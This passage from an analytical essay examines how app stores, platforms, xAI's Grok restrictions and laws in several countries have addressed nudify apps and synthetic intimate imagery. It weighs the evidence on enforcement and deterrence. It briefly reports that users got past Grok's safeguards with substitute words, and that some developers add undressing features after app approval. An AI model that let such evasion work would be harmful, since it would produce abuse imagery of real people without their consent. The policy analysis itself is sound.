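Apple and Google have removed many nudify apps from their app stores, mostly after outsiders gave them a list. After the Tech Transparency Project's January test, each company removed more than two dozen, according to the group's April report. Apple said it had removed 28. After the April test, which found about 20 apps on each store, Apple removed 15 and Google removed seven.

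The group's broader October search showed that such apps remained in the stores after these removals. Testing a single category of app measures the problem more consistently. Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in the Apple and Google stores*, published in June, describes a working paper for which researchers at Cornell and Georgetown manually tested 155 face-swap apps. They found that 109 (70%) could produce synthetic intimate imagery and that another 16 refused only some attempts.

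The other 30 apps presumably blocked every attempt. If so, developers can build a face-swap app that prevents this use, and the stores could require such a block for approval. The test measured what the apps could do, not how customers used them, but repeating it every few months on newly approved apps would show whether the stores' rules were working.

Removing an app from a store stops new customers from installing it there, but people who already have it can keep using it. The Tech Transparency Project found that apps it had installed on its test phones still worked after Apple and Google removed them from their stores. An app with ten million downloads could therefore keep many users for months. To measure the effect of removal, the stores would have to count how many people open the app before and after it is removed, and how many install a similar one.

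Three days after the group asked Apple for comment on its October findings, Apple announced an explicit ban on apps that generate non-consensual intimate imagery and a tighter rule against hidden features. Google said it had suspended the violating apps and restricted related searches. Sherman dismisses Apple's change as little more than talk, because the company had already prohibited these apps. The tighter rule on hidden features could still matter, since some developers add an undressing tool only after Apple has approved the app.

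Wired's report on the network of more than 400 disguised apps and websites came out on 2 November, about two weeks after Apple's announcement. Wired must have done much of the work before then, so the report isn't a fair test of the new rules. Reviewers would have to retest such apps after updates to catch them, preferably from an ordinary paying customer's account, because a developer may hide a feature from anyone who hasn't paid.

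### A nudify service that cut its rewards

A nudify service's own commercial decision appears to have reduced discussion of it on Reddit. Medeiros and colleagues tracked mentions of nudify services in six Reddit communities from June to November 2025. One service was mentioned far more than any other until October, when it changed its terms so that it could end its rewards programme and remove credits from users' accounts. Mentions then fell sharply, and most of the remaining ones were complaints about lost credits. The researchers conclude that a provider's actions can reduce the spread of these services.

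The timing makes it likely that the change reduced promotion. It is much weaker evidence that fewer people made images, because most of the mentions included referral links, which people posted to earn credits. One post about an undressing bot received more than 380 replies with referral links, and the researchers suspect that automated accounts posted some of them. If a service stops giving credits for referrals, such posts can disappear overnight even if existing customers use the service as much as before.

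Some users also moved to other services. When one person asked what had happened to an app they could no longer open, another replied with a referral link to an alternative. The data end on 21 November, less than two months after the change, so they can't show whether the service recovered. Payment records or estimates of website visits would be better measures, especially if they also covered competitors.

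Reddit could block referral links without judging every conversation. This would probably achieve more than banning the busiest accounts, because the promoters depended on many people who posted referral links an average of 2.4 times each.

### xAI's restrictions on Grok

Grok is a closed model, so xAI could restrict its use on X for everyone at once. In early January 2026, according to Techdirt, Musk said that people who used it to make illegal material would "suffer consequences". On 9 January, X began allowing only paying subscribers to generate images through Grok's public account. On 14 January, X announced that the account would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes such as bikinis, even for subscribers.

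The subscription requirement made misuse more expensive but did not make the model refuse anything. An audit of 43 incidents, which Fontana and colleagues cite, argues that charging for the feature brought in money without addressing the risk. The audit also found that users chose substitute words to get past the safeguards. It can't show how common this was, because the incidents were not a random sample of Grok's output.

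Fontana and colleagues began collecting data five weeks after the second restriction and found abuse throughout the period to 27 March, in about 3% of the conversations in which Grok produced an image. The restrictions therefore did not end the abuse. No study measured the same thing before and after them, so the size of any reduction is unknown.

Only 5.2% of the confirmed conversations involved replacing clothes with swimwear, while 42.2% involved removing clothes or increasing nudity. We would expect this pattern if X's restrictions had mainly blocked requests for bikinis. But this is weak evidence, because the swimwear figure is probably too low and nobody has sorted January's requests into the same categories.

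Researchers could make a fairer comparison by applying the Center for Countering Digital Hate's criteria to the pictures that Fontana and colleagues have already analysed. If 20% of those were sexualised by those criteria, compared with the Center's 65%, the sexualised share of Grok's public output would have fallen by more than two thirds.

A restriction on one version of Grok does not necessarily apply to the others. In April, another company's chat app was still using Grok to produce topless images. Nobody has tracked how many people moved from X to such apps, nudify services or open models.

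X could also act against the people making the requests. In Fontana and colleagues' data, 170 repeat requesters were responsible for 56.2% of the 1,526 confirmed cases. If X had suspended each of the 839 users after their first case, and none had come back with a new account, it would have prevented 687 cases, or 45%. Some would surely have come back, but X has the records to check how many. It could also require a verified phone number or payment card before letting a new account edit photographs of people.

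## Laws, prosecutions and regulators

xAI decided for itself how far to restrict Grok, and Apple and Google decided which apps to delete. A law can compel companies that wouldn't act on their own, and it can punish the people who make and share the images. But the laws that newspapers call "deepfake bans" forbid quite different acts:

- Making an image. Since February 2026, it has been an offence in England and Wales to create a synthetic intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one, even if nobody shares it. South Korea already punished making such images, but until October 2024 prosecutors had to show that the maker meant to distribute them.
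- Possessing an image. South Korea's 2024 amendments also cover buying, storing or viewing one, with up to three years in prison.
- Sharing an image. The United States, Australia and Britain all punish this, and a European Union directive requires every member state to do so by June 2027.
- Failing to remove an image. Platforms in the United States have 48 hours to act on a valid request.
- Supplying a tool. Minnesota and the European Union have banned some of the systems that make the images.

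Counts of laws, like counts of images, can mislead. *Congress's Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery*, a review by the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG), reports that all 50 American states had some protection against non-consensual intimate imagery when the federal law passed, but many did not cover images made with AI. Beck writes in *Fake Images and Real Victims* that almost every state already had a law regulating deepfakes. Both statements can be true because deepfake laws include those against fake election videos.

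| Jurisdiction | Rule | In force | Enforcement | Measured effect on abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Crime to publish an image or threaten to | 19 May 2025 | Three people charged by July 2026; two domains seized in June | No fall on three sites in the first months |
| United States | Platforms must remove images within 48 hours of a valid request | 19 May 2026 | Warning letters to 12 nudify services | None published |
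| Minnesota | Companies must not let users undress real people in photographs | 1 August 2026; on hold since 2 October | None known | None published |
| San Francisco | Existing law on unfair business practices | Suit filed in August 2024 | 16 websites sued | Ten sites closed or unreachable from California, according to the city |
| South Korea | Crime to make, possess or view an image | October 2024 | 1,553 recorded offences from November 2024 to October 2025 | None published |
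| England and Wales | Crime to create an image or request one | 6 February 2026 | No separate count known | None published |
| Australia | Regulator can order removal and seek civil penalties | January 2022 | One penalty of A$343,500; three nudify services withdrew | None published |
| European Union | Ban on AI systems that make this imagery | 2 December 2026 | Too recent | Too recent |

The last column is nearly empty because governments mostly count what their own officials do. The one entry based on a study of posting comes from Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, whose data end before the removal duty began.

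### Three defendants under the Take It Down Act

To convict someone of publishing a synthetic image of an adult, American prosecutors must show that the person in it is identifiable and did not consent, that the image is not a matter of public concern, and that the defendant meant to cause harm or did cause it. The maximum sentence is two years, or three if the person depicted is a minor. Beck counted three people charged under the Act by July 2026, 14 months after it became law.

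James Strahler, from Ohio, was the first person convicted under the Take It Down Act. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*, he harassed at least six women between December 2024 and June 2025 with nude images, some real and some made with AI. He sent fake videos of one woman to her co-workers, and told victims' mothers that he would circulate fakes of their daughters unless they sent him nude photographs of themselves. He pleaded guilty in April 2026, and Cole (2026) reports in *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* that a judge sentenced him to 15 years in September.

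Strahler's 15-year sentence is a poor guide to how severe the new law is. He also admitted cyberstalking and producing obscene images of child sexual abuse. Beck lists only one count under the Act, and because it was for images of adults, it could account for at most two of the 15 years. The Act became law only in the last weeks of his campaign, so most of what he did could be charged only under older laws.

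Strahler's case is discouraging evidence about deterrence because he continued after police had identified, charged and warned him. Police questioned him in January 2025, charged him with misdemeanours and served him with an order to stay away from the first woman. By April her co-workers were receiving the images. Police warned him again, and more women came forward in June, when federal agents arrested him. Prison will presumably stop him.

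Investigators found more than 24 AI platforms and more than 100 "web-based models" on Strahler's phone. Beck infers that he was looking for models made for sexual content, which seems right because there are so few general-purpose services. "Web-based" suggests that he used other people's servers, although those servers could have been running open models. If prosecutors in such cases published which model made each image, a few dozen convictions would provide better attribution data than any detector has so far.

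Federal agents arrested the other two defendants, a 51-year-old man from New Jersey and a 20-year-old man from Texas, on 20 May 2026. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography* alleges that in the year after the Act made such posts a crime, the older man published at least 360 albums depicting about 90 women, and the younger man about 113 albums depicting about 50. The younger man's alleged targets included women who were not public figures. According to Beck, one of his albums began with graduation pictures from a high school yearbook.

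The FBI connected the older man to his account by matching his profile picture with driver records. People who publish for an audience leave such evidence, and these two allegedly had around a million views or more each. A man who uses an open model at home and shows the result to nobody leaves investigators much less to find. For a similar reason, Beck doubts that the Act will do much about isolated cases involving former boyfriends, classmates or colleagues.

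### Seizing a website

In June 2026 American authorities seized two domains used by a large site for fake nudes of famous women, the first seizure under the Act. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*, Italian police had reported the site, and French police arrested a suspected administrator in Nice and seized cryptocurrency.

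French investigators found that the site depicted about 14,000 people and had 200,000 user accounts, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026). The site depicted about a hundred times as many people as the two men arrested in May allegedly did between them. Closing a site covers far more victims per case than prosecuting uploaders one at a time.

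Not all of the 14,000 victims were victims of AI. The site's landing page described its contents as digitally retouched and altered photographs of well-known people, which would include work done in Photoshop. The seizure therefore can't show how much of the harm came from open models.

An operator who still has the files can reopen the site under a new domain. The arrest in France and the seized money probably matter more than the American warrant, because they make reopening harder. Nobody appears to have measured where the site's four million monthly views went. Analytics companies already hold traffic data for the dozen most similar sites, and comparing the weeks before and after the seizure on 11 June would give a first estimate.

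Seizure counts also need checking case by case. In October, the U.S. Department of Justice's *International law enforcement operation leads to seizure of websites* (2026) announced the seizure of two more domains, and French police arrested another man. The site sold real pictures, many stolen from hacked accounts, along with child sexual abuse material. Adding this case to the June one would give four domains seized over intimate images in 2026, but only two were connected to synthetic imagery.

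### The 48-hour rule and the FTC

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the removal duty, and platforms can face civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. Shortly before enforcement began, the FTC reminded 15 large companies, including Meta, X, Apple and Reddit, of their obligations. On 20 May 2026, it sent warning letters to 12 companies that run nudify services because they appeared to have no process for requesting removal.

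The letters rely, unusually, on a duty that applies to a "covered platform". The FTC (2026) letter defines this as a service open to the public that either mainly provides a forum for what users post, or publishes, hosts or makes available non-consensual intimate images as a regular part of its business. A nudify service is not mainly a forum, so the agency presumably relies on the second part of the definition. The operator could reply that it does not publish images because it gives each one only to the customer who requested it.

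Even if the FTC is right, the duty is poorly suited to these services. A nudify service could comply by adding a form for people to request deletion of pictures of themselves. A woman who doesn't know that a classmate has uploaded her photograph won't fill in the form, and the service could keep making fake nude images of other people. The threat of penalties may still persuade some operators to block American customers or close. The letters were warnings, and the agency noted in them that it had made no formal finding of a violation.

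The FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (September 2026) directs victims to a complaints website. No lawsuit over the duty to take down such images appears to have followed by early December 2026. That could mean that most platforms are complying or that the agency is still building cases. The number of complaints and the share that platforms resolved after the agency contacted them would help to distinguish between these explanations.

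### Actions against the tools

In August 2024, San Francisco City Attorney David Chiu used existing law on unfair business practices to sue the operators of 16 undressing websites. His office said in 2025 that ten of the sites had gone offline or could no longer be reached from California. That count measures the defendants' compliance, but many of their customers could have found another site in a few minutes.

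In July 2026, Chiu turned to the companies that distribute the apps, sending Apple and Google cease-and-desist letters about 13 nudify apps (Tate, 2026, *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action*). "Ordered" in the headline is too strong, because such a letter is a demand backed by the threat of a lawsuit, and no court had ruled on it. The approach is still sensible, because an app developer can be anonymous and overseas, while Apple and Google have offices in California and a great deal to lose. But the letters covered far fewer apps than the 135 that the Tech Transparency Project counted three months later, using its broad definition.

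Australia's regulator, eSafety, has acted against both uploaders and services. In September 2025, in a civil case brought by eSafety, a court ordered a man who had posted fakes of prominent Australian women on MrDeepfakes to pay A$343,500. Two months later, after a formal warning from eSafety, a British company withdrew three nudify services from Australia. The regulator said that the services had received about 100,000 Australian visits a month and that school students had used them. In the same period, eSafety also got Hugging Face to adopt new terms of use.

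The 100,000 visits are an upper limit on what the withdrawal could have prevented, because some visitors would have returned through a virtual private network, which hides a user's location, and others would have chosen a competitor. A researcher could measure how many did by comparing Australian traffic to all nudify sites with traffic from New Zealand or Canada, since the services left Australia on a known date and stayed open elsewhere.

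British regulators have had to use related rules to act against nudify sites. In November 2025, Ofcom fined the operator of one site £50,000 for not using adequate age checks to keep children from pornography. Complying with that requirement would not have stopped the site from producing fake nude images of women. In December 2025, the government said it would outlaw creating and supplying nudification tools, and it put the ban into its Crime and Policing Bill.

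The European Union's ban is broader. A May 2026 agreement between the European Parliament and the member states extended the AI Act's list of prohibited practices to AI systems that make sexual imagery of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. According to the Parliament, the ban covers systems meant for this purpose and systems whose suppliers have not taken reasonable measures to prevent them from making such material. The agreement gave companies until 2 December 2026 to comply, four months after the Commission gained other enforcement powers under the Act on 2 August. Fines for prohibited practices can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

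### Minnesota's ban and xAI's lawsuit

Minnesota's law took effect on 1 August 2026. According to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026), it bars website operators, software developers and others from letting users create realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate body parts that the original photograph did not show. The penalty can be $500,000 for each violation, and victims can sue.

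xAI sued on 27 July and asked two days later for an order to stop the state from enforcing the law. A federal judge, Donovan Frank, refused. He found that xAI had waited nearly three months after the governor signed the law and had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm, according to the case record in AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. On 2 October an appeals court put the law on hold while xAI appeals. Its order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, as Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) notes.

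Neither ruling decided whether the law is constitutional. Frank's ruling was mainly about delay, and he called the constitutional issues complex and left them for later. News reports describe the whole law as paused, but xAI's original motion asked the court to protect only xAI. If the appeals court granted no more than that, Minnesota could still enforce the law against an ordinary nudify service.

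The size of the penalty explains much of xAI's concern. The company says its image tool has "rigorous protections" against undressing real people, and it has started suing users who it says evade them. If Minnesotans made a million edits a year and the filter failed on one in 10,000, the 100 failures would cost up to $50 million if each counted as a violation. xAI told the court that it would suspend features for users in Minnesota rather than take that risk, according to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026). Critics of the law can argue that this would prevent lawful speech, while supporters can reply that xAI should suspend a feature it cannot make safe.

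The two months the law applied could be useful to researchers. If xAI or any nudify service blocked Minnesota in August and reopened in October, abuse by its users there should have fallen and then risen again, with no similar pattern in Wisconsin or Iowa. A fall and rise that matched those dates would be much harder to explain by a new AI tool or a viral trend. The companies' logs would show the change most clearly. School reports would be less useful, because most of August is summer holiday.

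### Who is liable for an open model or an adapter

Most of these laws do not apply to the people who publish open models. The Take It Down Act punishes publishing an intimate image, but an adapter is a file of model weights, not an image. A host such as Civitai could well count as a covered platform because its users post pictures there, and it would then have to delete a synthetic nude if the person depicted asked. That person has no right under the Act to have the adapter deleted, even if someone used it to make the picture.

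Laws against making and possessing images also target the user. A British man who downloads an open model and makes a fake nude of a colleague commits the new offence, but the developer does not commit it by releasing the weights. Prosecutors might argue that someone who uploads an adapter for generating a private woman's likeness, with instructions for making fake nudes of her, has helped others commit the offence. That case would be much easier to make than one against the developer of a general-purpose model.

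Minnesota's wording could go further, because it names software developers. The developer of an open model plainly writes software that can make such images, but no court has decided whether the developer "allows" users to make them after they have downloaded the weights. If so, the only developers safe from liability would be those whose models can't produce nudity even after further training, which no current method achieves. Otherwise, the law would mainly affect closed services with imperfect filters and would not cover open models with none, a strange result for a law about the availability of tools.

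The AI Act exempts many systems released under free and open-source licences from its rules, but the exemption does not cover prohibited practices, so a developer can't avoid the new ban just by publishing the weights. It is unclear what "reasonable measures" means for an open model. Filtering the training data and testing the model after further training are plausible candidates and are close to what Kamachee and colleagues recommend. A regulator could also accept a filter that users can switch off, in which case the ban would change little. It is also unclear whether an adapter, which does nothing without a base model, counts as an AI system.

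The clearest precedent is the British government's Crime and Policing Bill, which proposed an offence of making, possessing or supplying an AI image generator made or adapted to produce child sexual abuse material. That approach works for a file with an obvious purpose, but it would not cover the typical celebrity adapter, which is trained on red-carpet photographs and labelled as safe for work.

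### Why a rise in arrests is ambiguous

South Korea has the most informative police figures. Its National Police Agency recorded 156 sexual deepfake offences in 2021, 160 in 2022, 180 in 2023 and 1,202 in 2024, the year the stricter law came into force. The increase in 2024 could mean that the law failed or that the police were finally enforcing it.

Both readings ignore how the number arises:

recorded offences = offences committed × share that come to police attention × share that police record

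Suppose people commit 10,000 offences in one year and police record 2% of them, or 200. The next year, a new law deters a fifth of the offenders and offences fall to 8,000, but publicity and a special police unit raise the recorded share to 15%, or 1,200. Recorded offences have risen sixfold even though abuse has fallen by 20%. Arrest numbers also depend on how many recorded cases the police solve.

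The timing within 2024 helps to separate these explanations. Police recorded 297 offences in the first seven months, or about 42 a month, which leaves 905 for the last five, or 181 a month. In late August, Korean media revealed Telegram groups in which people traded fakes of students and teachers, and the police announced a seven-month crackdown. The new offences took effect only in October, so the law can't have started the rise. People are also unlikely to have suddenly made four times as many images. More victims probably looked for pictures of themselves and reported them to police, who were taking such reports more seriously.

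From November 2024 to October 2025, the police recorded 1,553 offences, or about 129 a month, well below the 181 a month of late 2024. The law may have deterred people, but it could equally be that fewer people reported offences after the news coverage had passed. The figures are also hard to compare because the two periods overlap by two months and the newer law also criminalised possession and viewing.

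The series would be far more useful if Korean police broke it down by type of offence, how they learned of it, and when the suspect made the image. If images made after October 2024 became rarer while reports about older ones kept arriving, that would be decent evidence that the law had deterred people. Surveying students with the same question every year would be better still, because the results wouldn't depend on the police.

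### The case for deterrence

Supporters of criminal penalties have a good argument that casual offenders should be easier to deter than someone who has spent years making videos for an audience, because they have less invested in the activity. Making a fake nude image of a classmate with an app takes a minute, and many teenagers who do it may not think of it as a serious wrong. A clear offence gives teachers and parents something definite to tell them. In 2024, 548 of the 682 suspects whom Korean police caught for sexual deepfakes were teenagers.

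Prosecuting prolific makers could reduce the amount of material even if it deters no one, because a few people produce much of it. Researchers have found this pattern on MrDeepfakes, on 4chan and among Grok's users. Convicting ten such people could prevent thousands of images a year, at least until others take over.

Criminologists have mostly found that the likelihood of being caught deters people more than the length of the sentence, and here that likelihood is very low. Suppose 3,000 Americans published synthetic intimate imagery in the Act's first year, a figure that is invented but not unreasonably high. With three defendants, the risk of a charge would be one in a thousand, and the expected punishment would be about 18 hours in prison if everyone charged received the two-year maximum. Doubling the maximum would raise that to 35 hours. Charging 150 people under the current maximum would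 raise it to 36 days.

People don't calculate like this, and one widely reported 15-year sentence may frighten more of them than the calculation would predict, because few who read the headline will know how little of the sentence came from the Act. Still, posting on the three sites did not fall after the House vote, although that was before the first conviction.

Laws against privately creating intimate fakes are harder to enforce, because police will mostly discover the images when they search a phone for another reason or when a partner finds them. These laws therefore probably deter less directly. The stronger case for them is that they let police act when a woman finds a folder of fakes that nobody has posted yet. Under the American federal Act, police would have to wait for publication or a threat.

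### Free speech and overbreadth

Civil-liberties groups object more to the 48-hour rule than to the criminal offences. In a law review note, Greeno (2025) argues that the Act's ambiguous wording and overly few exceptions could chill lawful speech. *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, on Eric Goldman's blog, adds that Congress passed the Act with minimal debate despite serious concerns about due process. By contrast, *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), a memorandum from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls the law narrowly tailored and firmly constitutional.

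The critics are right that the Act encourages platforms to remove too much. It protects a platform from liability for removing lawful material in good faith, but a platform that fails to remove an image when it should have risks a penalty. If a moderator thinks a request has only a 10% chance of being valid, leaving the image up has an expected cost of up to $5,309, and removing it costs nothing. A cautious company will delete nearly everything reported, including adult performers' work that someone reported out of spite.

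That is a reason to fix the rule rather than abandon it. Congress could let the person who posted an image contest its removal and could penalise knowingly false reports, as copyright law does. The picture could stay hidden during the dispute, since a few days of delay would harm the poster of a lawful nude much less than the same period of exposure would harm a victim. Political speech is the exception, because a satirical image removed the week before an election may be worthless afterwards.

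Minnesota's ban raises a more basic problem under the First Amendment. American courts normally apply strict scrutiny to a restriction based on what speech depicts, so it must serve a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit* (Masnick, 2026) compares the ban with an older Minnesota law against sharing real intimate images, which the state's highest court upheld in 2020. The court relied on several limits in the older law, which defined the images precisely, required intent and a lack of consent, applied only to private matters, and had seven exemptions, including for journalism, medicine and education.

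As news reports describe it, the rule depends on what the picture shows, regardless of who asked for it. It could therefore bar companies from letting an adult performer use AI to alter a photograph of herself. Masnick, who thinks the apps deserve contempt, calls the law "ridiculously overbroad". He also points out that the ban is not limited to images of minors, although the state has defended it partly as a measure against child sexual abuse material, which was already illegal.

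Minnesota replies that the law is narrowly tailored, according to Reuters' *Elon Musk’s xAI loses Court Bid To Block Minnesota's AI ‘Nudification’ Ban* (2026). One practical argument for the ban is that a company that receives a photograph cannot easily tell whether the woman in it consented, and a user can tick a box to say that she did. A consent exception that nobody can check might make the whole law ineffective. But a service could ask the person depicted to prove consent with a live video, much as banks verify new customers, which makes a total ban harder to defend as the least restrictive means. A narrower law requiring such proof would probably still put most nudify services out of business, because almost none of their customers could provide it.

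Bans on possession are the hardest to defend under the US Constitution. Cole reports that in August 2026 a federal appeals panel held that the First Amendment protects having AI-made child abuse material at home if it depicts no real child. The charges for producing and distributing the material remained. The reasoning doesn't automatically extend to synthetic intimate imagery, which always depicts a real person. But a state that copied South Korea's possession offence would still have to persuade a court that a picture nobody else has seen injures the woman in it, and the evidence of harm is weakest for those pictures.
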